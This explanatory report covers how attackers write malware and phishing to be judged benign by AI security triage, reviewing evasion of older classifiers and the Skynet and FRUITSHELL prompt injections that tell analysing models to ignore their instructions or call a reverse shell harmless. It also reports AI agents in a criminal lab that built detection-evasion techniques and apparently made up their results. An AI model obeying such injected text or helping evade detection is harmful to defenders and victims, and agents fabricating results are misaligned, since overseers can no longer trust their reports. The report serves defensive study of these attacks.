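# Malware and Phishing Written to Be Judged Benign by AI Security Triage

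## How language models triage files, messages and alerts

A security operations center (SOC) is the team that monitors an organization's computer systems and handles alerts. It receives more material than people can read: downloaded programs, emails that employees have reported as phishing (messages that imitate a trusted sender to obtain passwords or money), and thousands of alerts from detection rules. Most of this material is harmless. Triage is the first sorting of it into items to close, watch or investigate. Since about 2023, security companies have given part of the sorting to large language models, the AI systems that also run chatbots. The model reads what other software has extracted from an item and returns a verdict, such as benign, suspicious or malicious.

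Malware authors and phishers have long tried to fool the person who opens a file and the scanner that inspects it. Some now also write text for the language model that triages files and messages, hoping that it will clear the item, rank it low or fail to rank it at all. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) described an early, clumsy attempt in real malware, which failed. The effect of such text depends on where the triage system gets its evidence and what happens after the model answers.

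### From file to verdict

A Windows program that an employee downloads may contain many megabytes of machine code, more than a model can take in at once. Ordinary software, called an evidence builder, therefore parses the program first and picks out the parts that tend to be informative, such as readable strings, the names of the system functions that the program imports, its timestamp, and the fields that name its maker and version. *ALIBI* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual next step, in which the evidence builder passes its selection to the model in a structured form and the model returns a verdict, a confidence score and a written explanation. The model normally receives one request per file.

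VirusTotal, a Google service that runs uploaded files through more than 70 antivirus engines, also analyzes files with a language-model tool called Code Insight. According to *Reversing at Scale* (Quintero, Bennett and Tarter, 2025), Code Insight first extracts parts of an Apple program: the points where execution starts, the main imports and exports, relevant strings and summaries of selected functions. Google's Gemini model then analyzes this material in one call, however large the program. The extract deliberately leaves out much of the program's logic, because VirusTotal receives more than two million files a day and fully reconstructing each one would take too long and cost too much.

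Language models appeal to analysts in large part because they provide written explanations. VirusTotal (2025) describes a Flash game that looked suspicious because it contained obfuscated code and encryption routines and gathered details about the computer. Code Insight reported no malicious behavior and explained that Flash games commonly do these things to prevent copying and tampering. Such explanations are useful to analysts, but a system that can accept an innocent reason for suspicious features may also accept a false one. A cover story is a false but plausible explanation that makes suspicious evidence look ordinary without instructing the model.

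*TRIAGE-CPG* (2026) includes a small test of how much different kinds of evidence affect the verdict, using 200 Windows programs, half of them malware. Given only metadata (the descriptive fields around the code), the model labeled one of the 100 malware samples malicious and the other 99 suspicious. It also labeled 46 of the benign programs suspicious. Most of its ability to tell the two groups apart came from the code. Adding metadata to the code cut false positives from 56 to 30 and left recall nearly unchanged. So the metadata mainly pushed verdicts towards benign, and a malware author can easily rewrite much of it. The test used a single model and a development set, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other systems.

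Some designs call the model more than once. Microsoft's *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale* describes a prototype in which the model analyzes a program function by function, using decompilers (tools that turn machine code back into something readable) and sandboxes (isolated machines for running suspect programs). The system records each finding in a log, the "chain of evidence", and a validator can check the claims in the final report against that log and expert statements. According to Microsoft's *Project Ire* page, the system starts from the file alone, with no metadata, telemetry or earlier labels. *MARS* (2026) tests another arrangement, in which the model only extracts claims about a program's behavior and a fixed scoring policy turns those claims into the verdict.

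### Emails and alerts

An email goes through similar stages, with more outside lookups. Morton describes the security company Red Canary's pipeline in *Train, triage, repeat*. Software first parses the raw message and adds outside information, such as the reputation of the domains in it. It then reduces the message to true/false features. Ordinary code computes some of these, and a language model supplies others, such as those about the text's intent or emotion. Fixed rules then decide the emails they match, and a model classifies the rest and writes an explanation for each. Microsoft's Phishing Triage Agent uses a wider set of tools. Microsoft lists analysis of the body text, threat intelligence, screenshots, and "detonation", which means opening links and attachments in a safe environment to see what they do.

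Unlike a file or message, an alert contains little information itself. It might record only that a certain command ran on a certain machine, so the system has to search for context. Google's *Triage alerts with the Triage Agent* describes an agent that first assesses the alert and its metadata and ends the investigation if the alert looks low-risk. Otherwise, it looks up addresses and file hashes in threat intelligence, checks when the organization first and last saw them, and reconstructs which process started which. It then labels the alert a true or false positive, with a confidence level and an explanation. The process takes 60 seconds or less on average. Triage has to be fast because there are so many alerts. *Information-Dense Reasoning for Efficient and Auditable Security Alert Triage* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical window of one to five minutes per alert, in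 which the system must assign a risk label from Low to Critical and send a structured record to response software.

Triage software can treat malicious and benign verdicts very differently. Microsoft has extended its phishing agent to cloud and identity alerts, in preview. According to Microsoft's documentation, the agent leaves an incident open for an analyst if it finds the alert malicious, but resolves the alert itself if it finds a false alarm. An analyst therefore checks the malicious verdicts but may never see a real attack that the agent mistook for a false alarm. *Detecting and containing AI-powered threats with Google Security Operations agents* (Ramsey and Chakravarty, 2026) explains that verdicts from Google's agent, which had investigated over 5 million alerts by June 2026, can also be used to close alerts automatically. CrowdStrike's *Charlotte AI* page describes a more cautious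 default, with no automated response until the customer configures one. Some tools can also act automatically on malicious verdicts, such as the community-built plugins presented by VirusTotal (2026), which scan the files an AI agent downloads and can quarantine known-bad ones.

*Be one step ahead with the Google SecOps Alert Triage and Investigation* (WendyWillner, 2025), a staff post announcing the Google agent, defines "false positive" as a lack of substantial evidence to support further review. Closing an alert with that label therefore doesn't require evidence that the activity was harmless.

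### Published accuracy

Precision is the share of flagged items that are malicious, and recall is the share of malicious items that the system flags. An attacker who writes malware or phishing messages to look benign to the model is trying to lower recall.

On public sets of Windows drivers, Project Ire reached a precision of 0.98 and a recall of 0.83. Microsoft then tried it on nearly 4,000 files that its other automated tools had failed to classify. There it reached a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.26, and wrongly flagged 4% of the benign files. These figures imply that a little over half of the files were malware, as were roughly half of the files Project Ire did not flag. Its malicious verdicts on these hard files were reliable enough to act on, but its benign verdicts were very weak evidence that a file was safe.

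On October 18, 2025, Code Insight flagged 164 of 9,981 Apple programs that VirusTotal had never seen, while antivirus engines together flagged 67. Manual review found malware that every engine had missed, as well as 30 false positives by Microsoft's engine, which Microsoft corrected. Quintero and colleagues also report a false positive by Code Insight, on a legitimate component whose behavior the model had described accurately. They do not say how many of the 9,981 programs were malware, so recall can't be calculated.

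The most detailed evidence concerns phishing. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, tested Microsoft's agent with 167 professional analysts. The agent made no mistakes on the trial's 93 emails, 11 of them malicious. On large random samples, however, Microsoft internally measured precision and recall of about 80%, which would mean the agent judges about one malicious email in five benign. The product closes emails it judges benign so that analysts don't have to look at them. Analysts with the agent found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute, and Bono attributes 83% of that gain to leaving the emails judged benign unread.

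Bono tested whether analysts would catch the agent's errors if they reviewed its verdicts. He took malicious emails, changed the agent's verdict to non-malicious, and attached an explanation that suited a harmless email of similar appearance. Analysts who saw these verdicts missed 46% of the emails, compared with 17% for a control group without the agent. Bono reads this as support for closing mail the agent judges benign without human review, because a second look adds little. That seems fair for ordinary mistakes, but it is less reassuring when an attacker is trying to fool the model. The planted explanations look much like what a successful attack would make the model write, and an analyst who has read the model's reasons is then a poor check on them.

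The makers of other products publish a single number. CrowdStrike reports that Charlotte AI agrees with the decisions of the company's own expert analysts over 98% of the time, and Morton reports 94% accuracy for Red Canary's email agent. Google also compares its agent's verdicts with those of human experts. A single figure does not separate missed attacks from false alarms, and when attacks are rare, it mostly reflects false alarms.

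*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) replayed four days of recorded activity through a live monitoring system and gave five common AI agent designs 1,247 alerts, 225 of them from attacks. The designs missed between 40.4% and 70.2% of the attack alerts. Many of the misses followed searches that returned nothing. In those cases, four of the five designs dismissed at least 88% of the attack alerts, although an empty result shows only that one search found no records. The team's new design, which demands stronger evidence before closing an alert, missed 3.1% of the attack alerts but sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, compared with 8.5–14.0% for the others. Nearly all the attack alerts came from two kinds of web scanning in a single scenario, so the exact rates are specific to that scenario. The errors occurred on ordinary attack traffic,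 with no attempt to mislead the model.

Some practitioners are more skeptical. An analyst at the antivirus company G DATA (2026) found that model-written malware reports often got key points wrong, even after five verification passes, and considered the verdicts the worst part. When the models could see VirusTotal results, they tended to rely mostly on those, and such verdicts add little for new malware that no scanner recognizes yet.

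### Who wrote the evidence

Much of what a triage model reads comes from the attacker it is supposed to detect. Every type of item contains both attacker-controlled evidence, which is anything whose content the attacker chose, and independent evidence, which consists of facts the attacker cannot easily control.

| Item | Attacker-controlled evidence | Independent evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Program | Strings, comments, section names, timestamp, claimed maker and product | A validated signature; behavior when run; where and when others have seen the file |
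| Email | Subject, body, hidden text, display name, attachment contents | Results of sender authentication; past correspondence with the sender; what links and attachments do when opened |
| Web page | Visible text, title, logos, code comments | Age of the domain; where redirects end; the address that receives a submitted password |
| Log entry | Usernames typed at login, browser identification strings, requested addresses, command text | The sensor and time of recording; which process started which; the account's earlier activity |

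The entries in the left-hand column take almost no effort to write. Choi and colleagues point out that models treat strings and metadata as evidence whether or not the program uses them. An attacker can therefore change the model's input without changing the program's behavior.

The entries in the right-hand column are independent of the attacker only to a degree. A criminal can steal a signing certificate or buy an old domain. Someone who has taken over a colleague's mailbox inherits its history with the recipient, and someone who controls a machine may be able to alter its logs. Malware can also check whether it is running in a sandbox and stop if so, which limits what observed behavior can reveal. Other entries are independent because the attack only works if they are true. A phishing page can carry any bank's name, but it has to send the stolen password to an address that the thief can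 read.

A phishing-detection agent can use a tool to open a link and observe that it leads to a login form. That observation is the defender's own evidence, but the attacker still controls the text on the page, which may go to the model along with the observation.

### Instructions and data in one channel

Prompt injection is text placed in a model's input data to change what the model does. It is possible because a language model receives the developer's instructions (what to look for, which labels to use) and the evidence from the file as a single sequence of text, and computes its answer from all of it. Developers mark where their instructions end and train models to give those instructions more weight. These measures may make a model strongly favor the developer's instructions, but they do not guarantee that it will ignore instructions in the file.

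A standard language model does not separate instructions from data. Words in a file's version field go through the same computation as the developer's instructions. By contrast, a program can send a database its command and the user's data separately, so that the database never runs the data as a command.

In indirect prompt injection, the text meant to steer the model is in outside content that the system fetches or receives, rather than in a message the user types. Triage is an extreme case because its purpose is to process outside content from people who may be hostile. The attacker does not need access to the model or the developer's instructions, and only needs to submit a file, send an email, or do something that leaves a log entry.

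Better separation of instructions from data would also solve only part of the problem, since a cover story contains no instructions. The model weighs the evidence as the developer asked, but reaches the wrong conclusion because some of the evidence is false.

### What the attacker wants and how studies count it

An attacker gains the most from a benign verdict, particularly where software closes benign items automatically. A lower priority can be nearly as useful, because analysts usually start with the most severe items, and a malicious file labeled "suspicious" may wait for hours or never reach the top of the queue. Choi and colleagues add that even when the label stays "malicious", lower confidence weakens the alert for whoever reads it next.

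The attacker may also try to prevent any verdict. A refusal trigger is content planted to set off a model's safety rules so that it declines to analyze the item. Other text may make the model answer in a format that the next program cannot read, and a flood of alerts may exhaust the system's capacity. According to Google's documentation, its agent does not automatically analyze alerts beyond its limit. A missing verdict helps the attacker much less if the surrounding software sends every such item to a person than if it lets the item through.

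Studies summarize these outcomes as an attack success rate, the share of malicious items for which the attack works. Choi and colleagues use two versions of this rate. Let *M* be the number of malicious items that the system labels malicious before any tampering.

- Strict attack success rate = items among *M* that become benign ÷ *M*
- Soft attack success rate = items among *M* that receive any non-malicious label ÷ *M*

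The soft rate also counts changes to suspicious or unknown, so it can never be lower than the strict rate. Because *M* counts only samples labeled malicious before the attack, a poor detector can still have a low attack success rate. In one test, Gemini 2.5 Pro labeled 35 of 50 malware samples malicious before the attack, so only those 35 entered the calculation. The other 15 were excluded, although the system had already failed to label them malicious.

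Some studies count more than changed labels as successful attacks. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026), which concerns industrial compliance documents and not malware, reports that 1,953 of 3,000 injection trials (65.1%) succeeded. The total includes attacks meant to break the required output format, which succeeded in 61–71% of trials depending on the task. Other studies count refusals as successes. Such totals are reasonable measures of disruption, but they aren't directly comparable with rates that count only changed labels. Results also depend on whether the attacker could learn from the system. Choi and colleagues allowed one query per sample in their main evaluation and fixed the added text beforehand. An adaptive attacker, who adjusts to a known defense or to its verdicts, might do better.

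### Why overall accuracy hides the damage

Suppose a SOC receives 10,000 alerts a day, of which 20 are real attacks. Its model closes 8,982 of the 9,980 false alarms (90%) and one of the 20 attacks (5%). Analysts receive the remaining 1,017 alerts, 998 false alarms and 19 attacks. The model sorts 9,001 of the 10,000 alerts correctly, an accuracy of 90.01%.

Suppose attackers raise the closure rate for alerts about their attacks to 50%. The model now closes 10 of these alerts a day instead of one, and handles false alarms as before. By the strict measure, the attackers succeed with 9 of the 19 alerts that would otherwise have reached an analyst, or 47%. Recall falls from 95% to 50%, while accuracy falls only from 90.01% to 89.92%.

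Few SOCs would notice a change of that size, and the analysts' queue shrinks slightly, to 1,008 alerts. Only 20 alerts in 10,000 are attacks, so a system that closed every alert without reading it would be 99.8% accurate.

Rechecking a random sample of closed alerts helps, but slowly. The model now closes 8,992 alerts a day, 10 of which are attacks. An analyst who rechecks 100 of the closed alerts each day, and recognizes every attack on sight, can expect to find one attack about every nine days, out of about 90 that the model closes in that time.

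## Evasion of machine-learning classifiers before language models

Machine-learning classifiers sorted email and programs for years before language models took over part of the work. A classifier reduces an item to measurable properties called features, combines them into a score, and flags the item as spam or malware if the score is above a threshold. It learns from labeled examples how much weight to give each feature. An attacker who can work out or guess those weights knows what to change to lower the score.

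### Spam filtering as a game

In the early 2000s many spam filters used naive Bayes, a method that adds up the evidence from the individual words of a message:

score = log [P(spam) ÷ P(legitimate)] + Σ log [P(word | spam) ÷ P(word | legitimate)]

Words more common in spam than in legitimate mail raise a message's spam score, and words more common in legitimate mail lower it. Spammers soon learned to leave the sales pitch unchanged and add innocent words until the score fell below the threshold.

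Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, modeled this contest as a game. The filter's owner loses a little when spam gets through and a lot when the filter discards a real message. The spammer gains when a message gets through and pays for every change made to it. The spammer's best move is then the solution to an optimization problem, which describes malware equally well. Given an original item *x*, the attacker looks for the changed item *x′* that

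- minimizes the cost of the change, *W*(*x*, *x′*),
- receives a benign verdict from the classifier, and
- still does its job.

The attacker changes an item only if the least costly change that would get it judged benign costs less than that verdict is worth. Suppose a message scores 3 points above the threshold, each innocent word lowers the score by 0.5 and costs 1, and delivery is worth 20. Six words are enough, so the spammer adds them. A message 15 points above the threshold would need 30 words, which cost more than delivery is worth, so the spammer would give up on it. Dalvi and colleagues use the costs to account for the requirement that the changed item still work, since a spammer has no use for an advertisement that no longer sells anything.

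The researchers tested the model on messages from a linguistics mailing list, 2,412 of them legitimate and 481 spam. With the costs they chose, a spammer could add up to 20 words per message. An ordinary naive Bayes filter missed 94 of the spam messages before the attack and all 481 after it. The researchers then built a filter that accounts for the attack. When a message looks innocent, this filter also estimates how likely it is to be disguised spam. It missed 93 spam messages and blocked no legitimate mail. When spammers could only replace words with synonyms, it missed 164, while the ordinary filter missed 408.

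The second filter succeeded partly because it had an exact model of the spammer, including the spammer's costs, and because the spammer did not know that the filter had changed. When the researchers ran the game for more rounds, the filter's performance swung between two levels and never settled. Words that spammers had overused began to count as signs of spam, so spammers dropped them. The same words then looked innocent again, and spammers went back to using them.

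### Padding with innocent words

*Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) called it unrealistic to assume that spammers know a filter's weights, and studied how an attacker might reverse-engineer a classifier without them. *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) then measured how much knowing the weights helps a spammer. Lowd and Meek trained two filters on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labeled. One used naive Bayes and the other maximum entropy, which also gives each word a weight but chooses the weights to separate spam from legitimate mail as well as possible. The table shows how many innocent words a spammer had to add to get half of the blocked spam through, using the best word list for each filter.

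| Spammer's access to the filter | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 112 words | 149 words |
| A few thousand test messages | 59 words | 20 words |
| More than 60,000 test messages | 29 words | 9 words |

In ordinary use, the maximum entropy filter let through 31% less spam than the other filter. But a spammer who could send test messages could fool it much more easily, because it placed larger weights on single words. A filter's accuracy on ordinary mail was therefore a poor guide to how well it would resist attack. Guessing with random dictionary words made a message look more like spam, apparently because so many spammers had already tried them.

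Lowd and Meek found one defense that worked, retraining the filter often. Attacks by spammers with access to the filter cut the amount of blocked spam by 63% to 99.9%. After retraining on 5,000 messages that included spam altered by these attacks, both filters blocked about as much spam as they had before the attack. But the test reused the word lists from the retraining messages, so it measured recovery from a known attack. Lowd and Meek wrote that they assumed, and hoped, that filters could retrain faster than spammers could find new words. They considered checking messages for lists of unrelated words, but rejected the idea because a spammer could easily work the words into ordinary-looking prose.

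### Classifiers that read raw bytes

Malware classifiers traditionally rely on features that experts choose, such as the functions a program imports. MalConv, a neural network that Raff and colleagues published in 2017, instead takes in up to two megabytes of a Windows program as raw bytes and learns which patterns matter. This saves experts a great deal of work and might catch patterns they would overlook.

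Kolosnjaji, Demontis and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Malware Binaries*, showed that a neural network used to detect malware could be fragile. They added unused bytes to 200 malware samples, choosing them with full knowledge of the network's internal weights. Up to 60% of the samples then passed as benign, although the added bytes made up less than 1% of the network's input. Adding random bytes instead had little effect.

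A later test did not reproduce that figure. Kolosnjaji and colleagues had trained their copy of MalConv on roughly half of a collection of 13,195 files. In *Exploring Adversarial Examples in Malware Detection*, Suciu, Coull and Johns (2018) trained theirs on 12.5 million, and when they repeated the attack, no sample evaded detection. Their implementation differed in a detail of how MalConv pads short files, so the comparison isn't exact. A different attack of the same general kind, also with full knowledge of the network, succeeded 71% of the time against their large model but almost never against a network trained on a small collection. Training on more data had made the network more accurate but also more vulnerable to this attack.

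Suciu and colleagues trace much of the weakness to MalConv's design. The network bases its classification on at most 128 short stretches of the file and ignores their position. Adding enough material can therefore displace the stretches that revealed the malware. Researchers have since built classifiers in which adding content to a file cannot lower its malware score.

The same team took files that had fooled one copy of MalConv and tested them on another copy trained on different data. At most two out of 400 fooled both. An attacker who could not obtain the defender's own model would have gained almost nothing from this attack.

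Success rates were lower again in a test from November 2026. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, which is mostly about alerts, Canale (2026) tried published evasions on a newly trained MalConv. Padding with random or benign bytes worked on at most 1% of files. Padding chosen with full knowledge of the network worked on 2.6% of files with one kilobyte added and on 16.8% with ten. Success rates for roughly similar attacks have therefore ranged from zero to 71%, depending on the training data and details of the attack, so they are a poor guide to how well an untested classifier would resist them.

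### Changing features and changing programs

An email usually still works after someone adds words to it, but changing one byte in the wrong place can stop a program from running. This constraint separates two kinds of evasion result that look similar when reported.

A classifier represents a program *x* as a list of numbers, called its feature vector φ(*x*). An attack in feature space looks for a vector close to φ(*x*) that the classifier labels benign. An attack in problem space must produce a program *x′* that still runs, still does the attacker's work, and has a feature vector φ(*x′*) labeled benign. A suitable vector may exist without any working program that matches it. Features also depend on one another, so an edit that moves one toward its target value can move another away. Pierazzi and colleagues (2020) analyzed this gap for malware, and Choi and colleagues apply the same constraint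 to their cover-story attack, because the modified file must behave as before.

*Learning to Evade Static PE Machine Learning Malware Models via Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Kharkar and colleagues, 2018) reviews earlier attacks and distinguishes those that produced working malware from those that did not. One group reported evasion rates of 50% to 84% against a neural network for Android malware, but it altered only feature vectors, assuming that someone could build an app to match each one, and never produced a malicious file. Another group modified real PDF documents and ran them in a sandbox to check that they still misbehaved. From 500 malicious documents, it produced nearly 17,000 working variants and evaded both of the classifiers it attacked every time. The second result is much stronger evidence, and it shows that having to keep the malware working does not by itself stop an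 attacker.

The need to keep malware working also protects some parts of a file far better than others. Kolosnjaji and colleagues and Suciu and colleagues both kept their samples working by leaving the running code alone and altering only bytes that the program ignores. However, MalConv accepts a fixed amount of data, and 13% of the malware samples that Suciu and colleagues examined for size already exceeded it, leaving no room for additions. Where there is room, an attacker can freely rewrite unused content to influence a classifier that gives it weight.

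### The Cylance bypass

In July 2019, the same weakness turned up in Cylance's commercial antivirus software. The software relied on a neural network that used about 7,000 features to score each program from −1,000 (most malicious) to +1,000 (most benign). Skylight Cyber's *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) reported that the model gave much higher scores to files containing text typical of one popular, legitimate program. Adding such text to malware, without changing its code, was usually enough to get it classified as benign. The bypass worked on all ten of the most common malware families of May 2019 and on 88.54% of a larger set of 384 malicious files.

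Cylance measured a lower success rate, 50%, in its own tests, according to the CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), an advisory from a US organization that coordinates responses to software flaws. The advisory notes that finding a successful bypass would take little effort at either rate, and that even unskilled attackers could use it.

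The researchers could study the product, including its model, on their own machines, as any customer could. Cylance kept a short list of exceptions for known software, and Skylight Cyber guessed that the bias arose when Cylance retrained its model to stop false alarms about programs like those on the list. If that guess is right, a routine correction for false alarms also gave malware a way to evade the model.

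Cylance learned of the bypass on July 18, the day of publication, and had distributed a fix by July 21. The fix removed the features that were easiest to manipulate, added checks for tampering, and changed the model to detect when a few features had disproportionate weight. In September, Skylight Cyber found that the bypass still worked on the home edition and said it could not check the business edition. The CERT Coordination Center did not expect an easy solution. It judged that attackers could almost certainly still evade the model by manipulating the remaining features, and advised customers and security companies to keep other kinds of detection alongside machine learning.

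### Learned shortcuts

Cylance's model had learned that files containing certain text are usually harmless. This was true of its training data, but the text was not what made the files harmless. Researchers call such a feature a shortcut. It predicts the label well on familiar data but fails when the correlation no longer holds, including when an attacker deliberately breaks it. Anderson and colleagues describe the attacker's aim in much the same way, as finding features that the model treats as evidence but that do not cause a program to be benign.

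In *Explaining Vulnerabilities of Deep Learning to Adversarial Malware Binaries*, Demetrio, Biggio and colleagues (2019) found shortcuts in MalConv by estimating how much each part of the input contributed to a verdict. The network gave weight to parts of the file that experts know to be irrelevant, and changing a few bytes there was enough to evade it on most of their samples. In Canale's 2026 test, the same attack worked on 0.1% of files. A newly trained network can therefore be free of this shortcut, though the same test shows that it can have a worse one.

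Canale assembled 184,103 Windows programs. The malware was very easy to tell apart from the benign software. A model that only counted how often each byte value occurs, without any information about what a program does, reached an AUC of 0.990. (AUC is the chance that a random malicious file scores higher than a random benign one; guessing gives 0.5.) MalConv reached 0.999993 and detected 99.92% of the malware at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. A second classifier, using structural features such as file header contents, did equally well.

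Canale then removed one family of benign software from the training data and used it for testing. These were programs built with Microsoft's compiler, including parts of Python and PowerShell. The results came apart:

| Test on an unseen family of benign build tools | MalConv (raw bytes) | Structural features |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.958 | 0.9996 |
| Malware detected at a false-positive rate of 0.1% | 0% | 99.2% |

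Despite an AUC of 0.958, MalConv gave 18% of the unfamiliar benign programs a score above 0.999, so a threshold high enough to spare 99% of them was also too high to catch any malware. With a fixed threshold of 0.5, it flagged 29.9% of the unfamiliar benign programs, compared with 0.09% of the familiar ones. A version of the network that reads whole files did no better, which rules out the explanation that MalConv had missed the end of large programs. Canale concludes that MalConv had learned to recognize the tools that built the familiar benign software, and so often classified programs built with other tools as malicious.

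Structural features held up in this test, but they do not always. On Apple computers, a model based on file headers fell from an AUC of 0.999 to 0.54, barely better than guessing. It had relied on malware coming in a format that bundles versions for different processors, and it failed on malware without that format. For Linux programs, Canale found a pattern that a classifier could rely on just as easily, a common build option present in 61% of benign programs and under 1% of malware. The test data matters more here than the type of classifier, because a high score on held-out files means little if those files share the same accidental patterns as the training files.

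The changes in these tests were the kind that happen when a company adopts new software, not attacks, and the first sign of trouble was a jump in false alarms. On another collection, a structural model's AUC stayed above 0.998 for eleven months, but its false-positive rate, intended to be 0.1%, rose to 0.35% and 0.62% in two of those months. Canale recommends watching the number of alerts, which changes before the AUC does. Monthly retraining kept detection between 96% and 99.5%, which supports the old advice from spam filtering, at least when no attacker is directing the changes.

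### Automating the search

Most of the attacks on MalConv required its internal weights. An outside attacker usually sees much less, perhaps only whether a product blocks a file. Anderson and colleagues (2018) trained an automated attacker with only that information. They used reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions and learns from rewards. The software altered a Windows program in ways that should leave it working, and received a reward when the detector labeled the result benign. After enough attempts, it could apply what it had learned to malware it had not seen before.

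Against one detector, the method got 12% of ransomware samples through, and 8% after the researchers retrained the detector on earlier evasive samples. They warned that they could not guarantee every changed file still worked. *MERLIN* (2022), which also used reinforcement learning, reports much higher rates of 74.2% against a classifier trained on EMBER, a public malware dataset, and 70% against a well-known commercial antivirus product. Anderson and colleagues found that such rates depend strongly on the dataset, so the increase may not reflect a better attack.

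Researchers have since used language models to evade malware detection. In 2025 the security company Outflank showed a language model that it had trained with reinforcement learning to get past Microsoft's endpoint protection. In *LLMalMorph* (2025), a language model rewrote the source code of existing malware. This typically lowered antivirus detection rates by 10–15% for several complex samples, but some of the rewritten programs no longer behaved as intended.

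Criminals have tried something similar. In 2026, the security company Sophos discovered a malware-testing lab after a computer in a customer's network set off alerts, and linked the lab to an active ransomware group. According to Help Net Security's *Sophos uncovers AI-powered malware lab built for EDR evasion*, the group ran test machines with Sophos and CrowdStrike products and also tested against Microsoft Defender. Several AI agents, coordinated by Claude Opus 4.5, read published security research, prepared test environments, ran experiments and wrote up the results. The lab covered more than 70 evasion techniques.

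The laboratory's own documents reported rising success rates, but Sophos found that the test data did not support them and thought the models had probably made up some of the results. This is fairly good evidence that testing takes less human effort, but only weak evidence that evasion has improved. In Lowd and Meek's experiments, finding the best word lists took more than 60,000 test messages. Agents can do that kind of trial and error unattended, provided someone checks whether their reports are true.

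### What changes with language models

An attacker facing a language model still wants the easiest change that produces a benign verdict and leaves the malware working, and content that never runs is still the easiest to change. Language models may also rely on shortcuts, as earlier classifiers did. In the *TRIAGE-CPG* test on Windows programs, metadata mostly shifted a language model's verdicts towards benign, much as the favored text had shifted Cylance's.

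The older classifiers worked on numbers. An innocent word helped a spammer because of its weight, regardless of its meaning or whether the added words formed a sentence. Choi and colleagues point out that their cover story leaves the suspicious evidence visible but changes how the language model interprets it. The two kinds of attack can overlap. Choi and colleagues' altered files also got past Windows Defender in 10 of 39 cases. They attribute this to the change in file structure, since Defender's detection did not depend on the story.

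Attacks that work through meaning avoid some of the difficulties of earlier attacks. An attacker can write a plausible explanation in English without access to a model's internal weights. The same explanation may also work on several models, unlike the altered bytes that almost never fooled a second copy of MalConv. Choi and colleagues wrote their text in advance and used it on models from three companies, and it lowered the verdicts or the confidence of all three, though to very different degrees. Retraining, the best remedy for spam filters, is also harder. A mail provider could retrain its own filter on last week's attacks, but a SOC that rents a language model can usually change only the instructions, the evidence builder and the rules around the model.

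Language models also help the defender. MalConv processed a program's name as just more bytes, so it could not recognize the mismatch when a program calling itself a calculator also recorded keystrokes. A language model can compare the claim with the imported functions and point out the mismatch. An attacker who relies on a false explanation therefore has to make it fit the rest of the evidence, which was not necessary when padding with innocent words.

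## Malware that tells the model to return a benign verdict

The simplest way to target a language model with malware is to include a message to the model in the file. The message does nothing when the program runs. It may tell the model to forget its earlier instructions, skip the analysis, or report that the file is clean. The malware's author hopes that a triage system will extract the message along with the rest of the evidence and that the model will follow it. This is a form of prompt injection, and it requires only a few sentences of ordinary language.

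### How the message reaches the model

Older tricks against analysis, such as encrypting a program's code or stopping when a debugger is present, make the program itself hard to study. Fetterman (2026) writes in *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, a report from the security research group Cisco Talos, that the new messages instead target the software that extracts text from a sample and submits it to a language model. Whether the model returns a verdict on its own or answers an analyst's questions about a piece of code, it receives the question and the file's contents together.

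Several things have to go wrong before the message changes a verdict, including the evidence builder passing it to the model. A script is plain text, so a triage system may give the model all of it, including the comments, which are notes for human readers that the computer ignores. Compilers discard comments, so a message in a compiled program is one string among many, and the model sees it only if the evidence builder selects that string or the model examines the code that uses it. VirusTotal's Code Insight deliberately leaves out much of a large program, so the model would never see some messages.

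For the attack to work, the model then has to treat the message as an order, or as a true statement about the file, and give it more weight than everything else it has read. The other evidence can be strong, as when a comment calls a script harmless but the lines below it open a connection to a remote computer and run whatever commands it sends back.

A wrong answer from the model matters only if the surrounding software acts on it. A sandbox that runs the program will record the same network connections whether or not the file contains a message to the model, and a fixed rule may send the file to an analyst whatever the model concludes. The attack is most dangerous where the model's reading of the file is the only check.

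### Skynet

In early June 2025, someone in the Netherlands anonymously uploaded a Windows program to VirusTotal. Text inside the file indicates that its author named it Skynet. A network of hijacked computers from about 2012 had the same name but appears unrelated. Check Point Research found a passage in the file telling an AI model to disregard its previous instructions, behave like a calculator, and reply that it had detected no malware.

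The program looked half finished. It checked whether it was running in a virtual machine, tried to read the files that store a user's remote-login keys, and started a client for the anonymity network Tor. But it printed the stolen data to its own output instead of sending it anywhere, and it set up resources it never used. Check Point Research thought it might be a single component or a proof of concept.

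The researchers had OpenAI's o3 and then GPT-4.1 analyze the code. Both models ignored the new instructions and continued the analysis. Check Point's *AI Evasion* adds that the model in the company's analysis system labeled the file malicious and flagged the attempted prompt injection.

This test used only one clumsy message and two models from the same company. Check Point Research considered the attempt far from working, for many reasons. We can therefore infer little from its failure about better-written messages, or about the smaller, cheaper models a company might use to sort large numbers of files.

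The author's motive is also unclear. Check Point Research speculated that it might be practical interest, technical curiosity, a personal statement, or all of these. Hendrik de Bruin, head of a security consulting unit at Check Point, told The Stack that the program was far less sophisticated than a state-backed group's work. The Stack reports that the author stored the message in a variable whose name is an obscene insult to AI, which fits a personal statement at least as well as a serious attempt at evasion.

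Check Point Research was more worried about where such attempts might lead. Some analysts connect a model to their reverse-engineering tools, and some of these setups let the model run commands on the analyst's computer. If the model followed instructions in a malicious file there, it could do more damage than a wrong verdict would.

### FRUITSHELL and its copies

FRUITSHELL is a simple script in PowerShell, a command language for Windows. It opens a reverse shell, in which the victim's computer connects to the attacker's and runs the commands it receives. A comment at the top tells AI systems that they don't need to analyze the file and describes the script as a harmless prime number generator, but Fetterman found no code in it for generating prime numbers.

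Check Point presented Skynet as the first documented malware with a prompt injection meant to evade AI detection. Fetterman, however, treats FRUITSHELL as the first, and Talos's samples of it go back to January 2025. FRUITSHELL is therefore probably older, although Skynet received public attention first.

Skynet's message contains an instruction to abandon the task, while FRUITSHELL's gives the model a reason to treat it as unnecessary. A false explanation can also mislead the model without any instruction. FRUITSHELL's explanation is easy to check against the code, since a program that computes prime numbers doesn't need to take commands from a remote computer.

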